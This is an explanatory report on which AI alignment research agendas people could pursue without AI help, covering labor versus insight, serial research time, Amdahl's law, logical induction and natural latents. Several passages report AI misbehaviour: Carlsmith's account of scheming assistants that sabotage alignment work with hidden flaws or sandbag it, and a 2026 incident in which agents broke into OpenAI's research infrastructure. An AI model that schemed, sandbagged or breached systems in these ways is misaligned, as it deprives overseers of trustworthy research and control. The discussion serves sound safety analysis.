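# Alignment agendas that human researchers could advance without AI assistance

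## Alignment research with and without AI help

AI alignment is the research field concerned with making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. The problem arises because developers train modern AI models instead of writing their behavior line by line. A developer starts with a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers, and runs a training procedure that changes those numbers until the network predicts text well and then until it scores well on tasks. A high score is evidence of how the network behaves in the cases the developer checked, but weaker evidence of what it has learned to aim at and how it will act in situations that never came up in training or that people cannot judge.

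Researchers have divided alignment work into agendas, each with its own central question, methods and idea of success. Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, goals, beliefs and concepts are. Other theorists look for mathematical guarantees, such as a proof that a weak judge can reach the right verdict by listening to two stronger systems argue. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behavior by the computation inside it. Experimental researchers in a wide range of other programs change the training so that a bad habit does not form, test finished models for dangerous behavior, or audit them for aims that ordinary use would not reveal.

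Some alignment research is mainly theoretical, while other projects require thousands of training runs. AI systems now do much of the coding and experimenting at the companies that build them, so experimental work takes far less human time than it used to. But researchers who study whether these systems should be trusted have reason to hesitate before relying on them.

### Object of study and assistant

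An AI system can have two roles in alignment research. Researchers can study it by training it, testing it or examining its internals, or they can use it as an assistant that does part of the research, such as coding, proving, searching, labeling or proposing ideas.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 account of how the company uses its own Claude models, describes an experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Supervision methods were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed roughly 23 percent of the gap in about a week. Anthropic then gave the problem to a group of Claude agents, programs that plan and carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with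 one another. They closed 97 percent of the gap over 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing.

In this experiment, the weak and strong models were the objects of study, and the agents were research assistants. The experiment needs the models but can be run without the agents, in which case the result after a week was 23 percent. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, since two people working a normal week would put in about 80 hours, a tenth of what the agents had. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

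In unaided alignment research, people study AI systems but don't use them as assistants. They can still use ordinary software such as compilers, search engines, and proof checkers like Lean, which verify every step of a proof once someone has written it. A tool is allowed if it carries out a procedure that a person has specified, but not if it supplies a step that a person would otherwise have had to think of or judge. This rules out having a language model write the proof that Lean checks, or using the AI-written answer that often appears above a search engine's list of links.

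It is hard to decide whether research counts as AI-assisted when one model grades another. The grader is an object of study if the researchers want to know how well models grade, but an assistant if they only want to avoid reading ten thousand transcripts. For example, Anthropic's figures for how often Claude succeeds at coding tasks come from a Claude judge, and people would need to read the sessions to make the same measurement without AI help.

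### Three settings

What researchers lose by giving up AI assistance depends on which AI systems they can still study. There are three settings to consider, all without AI help in the research.

In the *study-only* setting, researchers may study frontier models, the most capable models at the time, but may not use them as assistants. They lose only the models' labor, so they can still run every experiment if people write the code and read the results.

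In the *older-models* setting, researchers have only older or smaller models, perhaps because a developer has withheld the newest ones for security. They lose evidence as well as labor, since a finding about a small model may not hold for a large one. For example, Anthropic reports that the supervision experiment's result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a partial version of this setting that arose in August 2026. OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and confined it to research environments with higher security. Over the following week, computing power for training and experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, enough to offset about 85 percent of the drop. So researchers who lose access to the newest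 model carry on with the ones they have, though the allocation figures don't show whether they learn as much from them.

In the *halt* setting, AI development has stopped. Researchers can still study existing models, but they get no new ones with new behavior to explain. In return they get more time, which may be what unaided research needs most. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith warns in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that if AI labor speeds up AI development while safety work still depends on slow and scarce humans, the humans will not finish in time unless the problem turns out to need little work. That danger remains in the study-only and older-models settings, because AI development continues in both.

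### Why a developer might refuse the help

The more serious worry is that the assistant may pursue aims of its own. Carlsmith uses "scheming" for an AI that works against its developers to gain power, and describes two ways it could spoil alignment research. It could sabotage the work by planting flaws chosen to be hard to find, or it could hold back good work that it is able to do, which researchers call sandbagging. Catching either is harder than reviewing a human colleague's paper. A reviewer usually has good reason to think the colleague was trying to get the answer right, and Carlsmith points out that comparable evidence about an AI is harder to get. An assistant with no hidden aims can also make errors that escape notice, especially in arguments that no experiment can test.

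Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of 2025 were scheming, and plausible that the first systems able to match top human researchers would not scheme either. Events in 2026 have made the general worry more concrete. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had broken into its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used for training, and paused one stage of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The incident does not prove that the agents had a hidden aim.

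The companies themselves have taken a milder position than refusing AI help. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that uncertainty about alignment is a reason not to let AI systems design and build their own successors (recursive self-improvement) without human oversight. Requiring oversight still allows a great deal of AI assistance. OpenAI goes further and gives help with alignment as one of its reasons for building an automated researcher.

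### How much of the work AI now does

A developer that refused AI help in late 2026 would give up the tools that write most of its code. Anthropic reports that, as of May, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the share at his company at 80 percent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code*. At Google, AI generated 75 percent of new code in April, up from 25 percent in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026).

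Until June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ratio for interactive agents there had reached 6 to 1 by August. It adds that human attention has become the bottleneck, and that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

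Agents now also run investigations as well as write code. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Anthropic said the same month that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). In one standard exercise, the goal is to speed up the code that trains a small model. Anthropic's best model in April 2026 made the code about 52 times faster on average, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

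None of these numbers directly measures what would be lost without AI. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. When it polled 130 research staff in March, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI, and Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower. Faster coding also does not speed up everything else. As OpenAI notes, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and computing power also limits progress.

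The best outside estimate is accordingly smaller. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. If these figures are right, Anthropic without AI help would work at about 1.2 times its earlier pace, a loss of about 40 percent. The real loss would probably be larger, because the earlier pace already included some AI help. The comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

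The estimated speed-up is imprecise, though, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the basis for the estimate. The estimate also concerns work on making models more capable. There is no comparable figure for alignment research, and the supervision experiment is a single case.

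People still make the decisions. Very little of what OpenAI's agents write is high-level planning, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November test in which none of six models met the research group's standard for an employee on its own work tasks. People's advantage over the models is shrinking, however. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had led a session astray and asked its models for a better next step. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51 percent of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64 percent of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments where the person had gone wrong, the increase is more informative than the percentages themselves.

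Researchers who returned to working without AI would be out of practice, which no productivity figure accounts for. One Anthropic employee said in 2026 that they had not written any code themselves for about five months.

### Two routes to more research capacity

If ordinary researchers are too few and too slow, something has to add to their capacity. Carlsmith sets out two routes.

One approach is to automate the researchers. The milestone is what Carlsmith, borrowing a phrase from the alignment researcher Jan Leike, calls an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), meaning AI labor that safely does all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Carlsmith compares this with a humans-only path, on which people work out how to build an aligned superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, without AI help. An alignment MVP should be no harder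 to build than an aligned superintelligence. So if people could build the superintelligence alone, they could also build the MVP and then use it to reach the superintelligence faster. If they couldn't build the superintelligence alone, they might still be able to build the MVP.

The argument depends on the word "safely". It shows that trustworthy automated researchers would be worth having, and that people able to solve the whole problem could build them. But it gives no method for telling a trustworthy automated researcher from one that only looks trustworthy, a difficulty Carlsmith spends much of the essay on. A developer who cannot tell them apart still has to rely on human labor.

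The other route is enhanced human labor, which for Carlsmith includes brain-computer interfaces, other biological interventions, and whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer). Enhanced people might have human values by default, whereas an AI has to acquire them through training. But the technology would take a long time to develop without AI, and biological researchers would still think at biological speed and could not be copied. Only emulations would avoid those limits on speed and copying, and Carlsmith would use AI to develop them quickly. Carlsmith supports careful work on enhancement but thinks it unwise to count on it, because most versions would first require a long pause in AI development. In the narrower, biological sense, an enhanced researcher is a person made more intelligent by biological means than they would otherwise have been, so the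 term excludes emulations.

Without AI help, alignment research would be left to people as they are and, perhaps later, enhanced people. How far they could get depends on what kind of problem alignment is. Anthropic argues that ideas that change the field of AI arrive years apart, and that in between, developers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. If alignment advances in the same way, unaided researchers would lose most of what moves it forward. They would lose much less on any parts that depend on a concept nobody has found yet.

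Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating research that experiments or formal proofs can check, and less so about automating conceptual research, which people can check only by thinking it over. Much of the research that can be checked by experiment or proof also takes the most coding and experiments, so a developer who refuses all AI help gives up the most in the programs where that help would have been easiest to verify.

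## How to tell what holds a research program back

A developer that refuses AI help gives up labor, so how much a program loses depends on how much labor it needs. Research also takes ideas, computing power and verification of results, and a team short of one of these gains little from plenty of the rest.

### Five inputs

Suppose a team wants to test whether a model deceives its developers. The team first needs an idea, in this case a definition of deception precise enough to score. Engineers then build the scenarios and the code that runs them. The experiments, perhaps hundreds of runs on different models, take computing power. Finally, someone has to check the result, because a high score might only mean that the models misread the scenarios. If the definition is wrong, a larger staff will build a larger test that still doesn't measure deception.

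A program is *insight-bound* if it mainly lacks the right concept, definition or argument, and *labor-bound* if it mainly lacks the labor for experiments, engineering and routine analysis. Many programs are a mixture, and the mixture changes over time. For example, the deception test is insight-bound until someone finds a good definition, and probably labor-bound for a while afterwards.

A research program can also be held back by a shortage of computing power, rather than by too few researchers or a lack of clever ones. Carlsmith notes that alignment experiments often need much less computing power than experiments on making models more capable. That would change if pretraining, the long first stage of training, turned out to produce scheming models. Researchers would then have to repeat pretraining in many variants to find one that doesn't, which would take a lot of computing power even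 with more or cleverer researchers.

A research program can lack either the labor or the understanding to check its results. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical set of ten papers that each give some evidence that a new model is not scheming. If all ten rest on the same theory of how models behave, they can all be wrong together, and the risk is much higher than it looks to a reader who treats them as independent. Ten reviewers who read one paper each could approve the whole set without noticing the shared theory. Reviewers can divide up the reading, but finding the common assumption takes someone who understands all ten papers.

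### Practical tests

One way to tell what holds a research program back is to ask whether it would finish much sooner with ten times as many competent staff. A team that reads records of model behavior for signs of cheating would, but a mathematician looking for the right definition of a goal would gain much less from nine colleagues.

Another way to tell is to ask whether anyone can write down the next step as a task for a newcomer. Africa (2026) sorts tasks similarly in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, a memo for a team that plans and funds alignment research. Running a standard set of tests on a new model is easy to specify, and so is proving a lemma when the proof strategy is clear. Designing a new test for flattery or finding the proof strategy is harder to specify. Formalization, which means turning a vague question into precise definitions so that people can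 prove or measure something, is harder still. For example, researchers speak of a model's "persona", but it is unclear whether they should define it as a state that the model tends to return to, a hidden variable behind its behavior, a cluster in its internal activity, or something else. Nobody can assign the measurements until someone chooses a definition. Judging which directions deserve the effort at all is even harder to specify than formalization.

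Africa concludes that formalization is the main bottleneck, and reports that in three of its five agendas, the team explicitly says it has not found the right precise questions. Five agendas is a small sample, and the team favors theory. In March 2026, Africa expected AI to take over nearly all of the well-specified work within a year, but to speed up formalization only about twofold over the following 18 months. Africa also admits that there is hardly any quantitative evidence about how well AI formalizes.

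A step that looks easy to specify can still contain unsolved problems. Africa cites Google DeepMind's work on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. The work went slowly, even though the team was strong and had access to automation, because many obstacles were hard to foresee. One was that jury members tended to make the same mistakes.

It also helps to ask whether there is a score to improve. If there is, people can try many variations and keep what works, which AI agents have become good at doing. Leike, who works at Anthropic, lists several areas with a score in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Researchers score methods for supervising stronger models as Anthropic did in its supervision experiment. They measure the alignment of a finished model by having one AI system try to provoke it into misbehaving while another judges the outcome. Where no score exists,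 Leike suggests writing a rubric and revising it until it is hard to cheat.

A score makes a research program labor-bound only if the score measures the right thing, and researchers still have to work out whether it does. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, by a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, explains why this is difficult. Developers who want an AI that makes money can test it with a virtual trading account, then with a real one, and finally by letting it run a company. Each test is more direct and riskier than the one before, but even a reckless developer could learn something from the last one. An equally direct test of an alignment method would be to deploy a superintelligence and see whether it causes a catastrophe. Researchers therefore have to use safer substitutes, such as whether a piece of alignment research looks good to human evaluators,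 but optimizing for that may produce research that only looks good.

### Serial time and researchers who do not "stack"

More staff cannot speed up work whose steps have to follow one another. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its theoretical work on alignment, argues that this serial work is the scarce part of alignment research. A late influx of money and talent could complete only the parallel work, which people can do at the same time.

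Soares illustrates the point with a toy model in which aligning an AGI, an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of that research, 900 person-years can be split into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish it in five years. Soares thinks it would more realistically take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years consist of four problems that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to solve them. If someone's work brings AGI two years closer, there is no longer enough time, even if the same work completes all 900 person-years of the divisible research.

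The result of the ten-times-the-staff test depends on the size of the team. Twenty people would need 50 years to do everything in the toy model and 40 people would need 25, but 400 people would also need 25. Once the team has 40 members, the finishing date depends only on the tenth of the work that can't be divided.

As a rule of thumb, Soares counts work as more parallel the closer it is to observing how existing systems behave, and as more serial the more it needs a good theoretical framework. Many people could study the mind of one particular AI at once if they had tools for seeing into it. Finding the right concepts for thinking about minds in general is more like Einstein's work on general relativity or Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which Soares thinks needed someone to withdraw for years and rethink the basics. Fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts,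 and in the worst case, replacing them takes a new generation of researchers who have learned enough of the old framework to see the problem and are young enough to look at it afresh. If alignment needs three such rounds, a five-year effort will not be enough, however many people work on it.

Soares also observes that leading alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that four times as many of them would not finish in a quarter of the time. Each new person with the vision to lead research seems to start a new direction. Soares sees almost no overlap between the programs of Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, John Wentworth, Adam Shimi and Vanessa Kosoy. Close collaborators and support staff might make one such person about twice as fast. Soares has tried and failed to get several leaders to work in the same direction, but allows that someone else might manage it. In the extreme case,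 every approach would succeed after 30 years of study, and adding more leaders would not produce a solution any sooner.

The extreme case depends on every approach taking equally long. Suppose instead that each takes between 10 and 50 years, with all lengths equally likely, and that all start together. On average, a single approach then takes 30 years, the first of three to succeed takes 20, and the first of nine takes 14. If most approaches fail, trying more of them also raises the chance that at least one works. Soares grants that newcomers shorten the expected time a little. So an insight-bound program can still use more people, though each addition helps less than the last.

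Some theoretical work can also be divided among researchers, but only after someone has formalized it. Once the terms are defined, a group can split a proof into lemmas, give each to a different mathematician, and use a proof checker to confirm that they fit together. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit theory group, has moved toward problems that it can divide. Such division is compatible with Soares's argument if formalization is itself slow and serial. But a program can change from serial to parallel quite suddenly, so a description of it may soon be out of date.

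Others doubt that alignment needs a great insight. Engineers reached space, and went from vacuum tubes to modern chips, by improving and combining many components, none of which solved the hard problem alone. Building an aligned AI is also an attempt to make something, so it may progress the same way. The comparison is less reassuring for superintelligence than for models that are safe to get wrong, because engineers could build another rocket after one exploded, while a failed superintelligence might not leave us a second try.

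The toy model also assumes that people know which four problems deserve 25 years. In practice they have to find out, and experiments may be the quickest way. A theorist who spends a decade on the wrong question also uses up serial time, so some parallel work may be worth doing early to guide the theory. Soares doesn't measure how much of alignment research is serial, and he says the real picture is more complex than the model. The distinction between serial and parallel work is sound, but it doesn't show that any particular program is mostly serial.

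### Crisp and fuzzy, empirical and conceptual

Researchers who write about automating alignment use two other distinctions that resemble the one between insight and labor. Bowkis and colleagues borrow one from Leike, between *crisp* and *fuzzy* tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about how well someone has done it.

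Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Few people could state exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but almost anyone can recognize one. Fuzzy tasks cause trouble when human judgment about them is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, the medium through which light was thought to travel. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without good evidence, and physicists gave it up only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Even work that looks crisp contains fuzzy decisions. For example, someone who attacks a model to find its weaknesses has to choose which behaviors to look for, how to build the scenario and how to interpret what the model did.

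Carlsmith classifies research by how people evaluate it. In the simplest case, they check whether a number went up. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, they judge experiments, interpretations and predictions, or check mathematics, and they have a good record of eventually agreeing. *Empirical* alignment research is mostly of this type. *Conceptual* research is work that experiments and formal methods can't settle before people have to rely on it. Carlsmith's main examples outside alignment are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where disagreements tend to persist. Within alignment, it includes theories of what an agent is and plans for supervising AI systems that do not exist yet. Research can also change category. Some ideas about deception were purely theoretical until models became capable enough for researchers to test them.

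Whether a problem is crisp or fuzzy, or conceptual or not, does not determine whether it needs mainly insight or labor. Proving a theorem that nobody has been able to prove is a crisp problem, but it may be held up by one missing idea. Judging whether each of ten thousand conversations was manipulative is fuzzy, but mostly laborious. Relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research because physicists could test it through its predictions and mathematics. A safety assessment is partly conceptual because nobody can test its conclusion before relying on it, but much of the work is collecting results and tracing which assumptions they share.

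Empirical programs can also get stuck for lack of an idea. Suppose two laboratories time how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a chemical signal. One gets about 1 millisecond and the other about 10, and each gets the same result whenever it repeats the work. The first laboratory may have instead timed how long the chemical takes to clear the gap between the cells. Repeating the work again will not reveal this, because the error lies in an unstated assumption.

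Leike reports that Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 trying to make its methods for overseeing AI work succeed on hard fuzzy tasks, and made little progress. He writes in *Alignment is not solved* that the team doesn't really know why. Its best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it has correct answers don't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques have nothing to improve. The team had staff, computing power and AI assistants, so a shortage of labor probably didn't hold it back.

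The distinctions between crisp and fuzzy research and between empirical and conceptual research indicate how well people could check an AI's work, while the distinction between insight and labor indicates how much they would lose without it. A developer deciding whether to refuse AI help needs to know both, since AI help with a program may be both valuable and untrustworthy.

### Estimating the speedup

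Simple arithmetic connects a program's mixture of work to the effect of better researchers or lost assistants. Let *p* be the share of the program's time that goes into one kind of work, and let that work become *s* times faster. If the whole program used to take one unit of time, the unchanged part still takes 1 − *p*, and the improved part now takes *p*/*s*. Therefore:

total speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

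Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computer engineering, the speedup from improving one part of a process is limited by the share of time that part takes. In one imaginary research program without AI help, thinking takes 80 percent of the time and routine labor takes 20 percent. In another, the shares are reversed. If the researchers think five times faster, the thinking-heavy program takes 0.2 + 0.8/5 = 0.36 of its original time, so it runs about 2.8 times as fast. The labor-heavy program runs only about 1.2 times as fast.

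The same formula gives the slowdown from losing an AI assistant. If the AI does the routine labor ten times faster than people, the labor-heavy program takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of its unaided time, so it takes 3.6 times as long without the AI. The thinking-heavy program takes 1.2 times as long.

| Change | Program that is 80% thinking | Program that is 80% routine labor |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers think 5 times faster | 2.8 times faster | 1.2 times faster |
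| An AI that did the labor 10 times faster is gone | takes 1.2 times as long | takes 3.6 times as long |
| Both changes together | 2.3 times faster | takes 3 times as long |

The last row compares fast thinkers without AI to ordinary researchers who have it. In the thinking-heavy program, the fast thinkers finish much sooner. In the labor-heavy program, they take three times as long as the researchers with AI. Even infinitely fast thinking would not make them as fast, because the routine labor alone takes 0.8 of the original time.

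Leike applied the same reasoning to automation in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). Leike said AI would have to do 99 or 99.9 percent of the tasks to get very large gains in research output. If AI does 99 percent of the work instantly, the remaining 1 percent limits the speedup to 100 times, and at 99.9 percent the limit is 1,000 times.

The shares depend on when they are measured. The percentages in the example describe the programs without AI. Once an AI has made the labor ten times faster, labor takes up only 29 percent of the time in the labor-heavy program. Someone who measured the shares then would mistake the program for a thinking-heavy one and badly underestimate how much it would slow down without the AI.

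In January 2026, Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that decisions that depend on research taste took up only a very small fraction of the time his team spent on alignment research. Claude was already writing almost all of the team's research code and reading most of the transcripts. If so much of the team's time still went to other work after AI had sped up much of the labor, the same research would be even more labor-heavy without AI.

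Leike also mentions an informal poll of alignment managers from around November 2025. They were willing to give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. If output is proportional to staff, the tools made a team about 1.1 to 1.3 times as productive. Such a total does not determine *p* and *s*, because a gain of 1.33 could mean that half the work became twice as fast or that 28 percent of it became ten times as fast. If output grows less than proportionally with staff, losing a quarter of them reduces output by less than a quarter, and the tools helped less than these figures suggest. The tools have also improved a great deal since then.

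### Where the formula fails

The formula adds thinking time and labor time as if one always followed the other. In Soares's toy model, they run in parallel. With 184 people, the divisible research takes five years and the four long problems take 25, so making the divisible research ten times faster would not make the program finish sooner. The relevant share is therefore the share of the work that determines the finishing date, which can be very different from the share of staff hours.

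The formula also keeps the amount of labor fixed, but a better idea can make experiments unnecessary. Better judgment can therefore speed up a program far more than the small share of time people spend exercising it would suggest. Suppose the fast thinkers in the labor-heavy program choose their experiments so well that they need only half as many, and the other routine work also halves. The program then takes 0.04 + 0.4 = 0.44 of its original time, a speedup of 2.3 instead of 1.2.

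Extra labor can also make up for poor taste. Leike suggests that models with poor taste could try many things, filter the findings and replicate the most interesting ones. Africa reports a similar view, that brute force can partly replace human intuition in machine learning but works less well in theoretical computer science, where it is hard to verify that someone has chosen the right abstraction. When labor is plentiful, teams run experiments they would otherwise have thought harder about or skipped. They would not run all of these by hand if they lost their AI assistants, so the estimate that work would take 3.6 times as long is probably too high for a team that can plan around the loss.

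The formula is most wrong when people at their present level of ability would never solve the problem. Carlsmith considers the possibility that humans, even with help from AI systems weaker than top experts, are not smart enough to build a trustworthy automated researcher. If an essential idea is out of reach, the time without enhancement has no finite value, so no speedup ratio can be calculated. For a program that is 80 percent routine labor, the formula gives a speedup of only 1.2 from faster thinking, but the program could still depend entirely on someone more intelligent to supply the missing idea.

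## Agent foundations: what agents, beliefs and concepts are

Agent foundations comes closest to needing only new ideas to make progress. Its researchers look for definitions of goals, reasonable beliefs and shared concepts that are precise enough to prove theorems about. Alex Altair, who works in the field, describes the job in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025) as reading mathematics books, pacing around thinking, and trying to formulate and prove theorems. Altair has never had an experiment as the next step. The nearest equivalent is checking whether someone has already published an idea, or trying it out on another researcher.

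If a developer refused AI help, this program would therefore lose very little engineering. The 2025 paper on natural latents, one of the field's main recent results, needed only one short script, which sums about a million terms to check one example. Researchers would lose help with proofs, but the central proofs are often short once someone has found the right definition.

The case for this work is that engineers can build an approximation more safely if they know what it is supposed to approximate. Many practical statistical methods approximate Bayesian inference, the standard mathematical rule for updating beliefs on evidence, so researchers can judge those methods against that rule. Researchers have no such ideal for an AI that reasons about its own reasoning, or for one in a world too large for it to model. They also have no agreed account of when an AI's concepts match a person's. Logical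 induction, infra-Bayesianism and natural latents address these three gaps respectively.

### Logical induction

Probability theory has rules for updating beliefs after an observation, but not after more thought. For example, someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π might reasonably give a one-in-ten chance that it is a 7. But if it is a 7, that fact follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, and a conclusion has to be at least as probable as a statement that implies it. A perfect Bayesian would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. No real reasoner can meet that standard, including an AI that predicts what a long program will do or what it will itself conclude tomorrow.

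*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's beliefs as market prices. Each day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every mathematical sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if it is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 10 cents stands for a probability of 10 percent. Meanwhile, a slow process finds proofs and adds the proven theorems to a list. Traders see the prices and decide what to buy and sell. A trader is *efficient* if the time it needs to work out its strategy for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

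On any given day, the theorems proved so far rule out some ways of assigning true or false to all the sentences. A trader's holdings have a value under each assignment that is still possible. The trader *exploits* the market if those values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit.

Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share every day, and the proof arrives on day 10. Before the proof arrives, the trader can lose at most the $4.50 it paid for nine shares. After 1,000 days it has paid $500 for shares worth $1,000, and its profit keeps growing by 50 cents a day, so this reasoner is not a logical inductor.

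A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose there is a proof of "φ or ψ", but no proof of either φ or ψ alone. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 together, and they are worth at least $10 under every truth assignment consistent with the proof. A market can avoid this kind of exploitation only if its prices are consistent with the logical relations between sentences, including sentences that nobody will ever settle.

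It is not obvious that any prices could satisfy the definition, because the prices must account for the trades, which depend on the prices. The problem is worst for a sentence like "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents". The sentence is true if its price is below 50 cents, so traders buy, and false otherwise, so they sell. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would stop it from trading. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. They combine the traders into a single "supertrader", which includes more of them each day, and set the prices where it has nothing to gain. This gives a computable logical inductor for any proof-finding process.

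Garrabrant describes how logical induction came about in *History of the Development of Logical Induction*. Work began around June 2013. By the end of that year Garrabrant had met Abram Demski, who was almost the only other person attempting the same thing, and in 2014 they gave up on their first proposal. They then had two goals. One was to assign the right probabilities to sentences whose truth looks random, such as claims about the first digit of an enormous number. The other was for the probabilities to converge to a consistent set of beliefs. Demski's earlier method achieved the second goal, and by March 2015 Garrabrant had an ugly algorithm for the first, but nothing achieved both.

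In February 2016, Garrabrant noticed that both goals were special cases of one requirement: no gambler who starts with finite wealth and sees the probabilities each day should be able to win without limit. One kind of gambler profits from a reasoner that misses the first goal, and another from a reasoner that misses the second. A colleague, Jessica Taylor, pointed out that continuity would deal with the circular prices, and they proved the central result the same day. Cleaning up the theory took another six months, though the first algorithm they found already had essentially all the properties in the published paper.

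The idea took about two years and eight months, and the main proof took less than a day. For much of that time, one or two people formed the core of the effort, and Garrabrant went full-time only in December 2015. Colleagues also helped: one of Taylor's lemmas went into an intermediate result, and her suggestion about continuity came from related work on a different problem. This fits Soares's view that leading researchers cannot simply divide a problem among themselves, but it also shows how a few people with related ideas can help reach a result sooner.

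Much of the work that followed was closer to routine. Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from reasoning about mathematics, some of them incompatible with one another. They designed their algorithm to have two of these properties, that a computer can run it and that efficient traders cannot exploit it. They then proved that ten more follow. In many of the proofs, they assume that the prices lack some property, describe a trader who would profit from this, and conclude that no logical inductor can have that flaw.

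One of these results concerns facts that are easy to state but slow to prove. Imagine a program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although no general proof of this exists. Running the program proves the claim for any single input, but the runs take longer and longer. A logical inductor eventually gives the claim about the *n*th input a probability close to 1 by day *n*, even if that run will not finish for a million days. If it kept pricing such claims below, say, 95 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the run to finish and make a profit of at least 5 cents.

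None of this yields a usable program. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical, with an "abysmal" running time and no computable bound on how long its beliefs take to become good. Nobody can direct it to think about a particular question. It also isn't guaranteed to give sensible answers about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. An agent that is itself a deterministic program needs such answers to make decisions, because it has to compare what would happen if it produced each of several outputs, and all but one of those cases are mathematically impossible. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that practical methods might borrow from logical induction the way machine learning borrows from other idealized theories of prediction, but they said this still had to be tested empirically.

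### Natural latents

A developer who wants an AI to avoid harming people needs the AI to have an internal concept that matches what people mean by harm, but there is no general guarantee that it will. Two minds can make identical predictions about everything they see while using quite different internal concepts, a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one mind can be certain that another mind's concepts will include its own.

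Wentworth and Lorell model concepts as latent variables, quantities that explain observations but that nobody observes directly. A coin's bias is an example. Let X₁ be the first 1,000 flips of a coin of unknown bias, and X₂ the next 1,000. They define two conditions that a latent variable Λ might meet.

*Mediation* means that X₁ and X₂ are independent of each other given Λ, or in symbols:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

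The bias meets this condition exactly. Someone can learn about the second half of the flips from the first half only if they don't already know that the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time.

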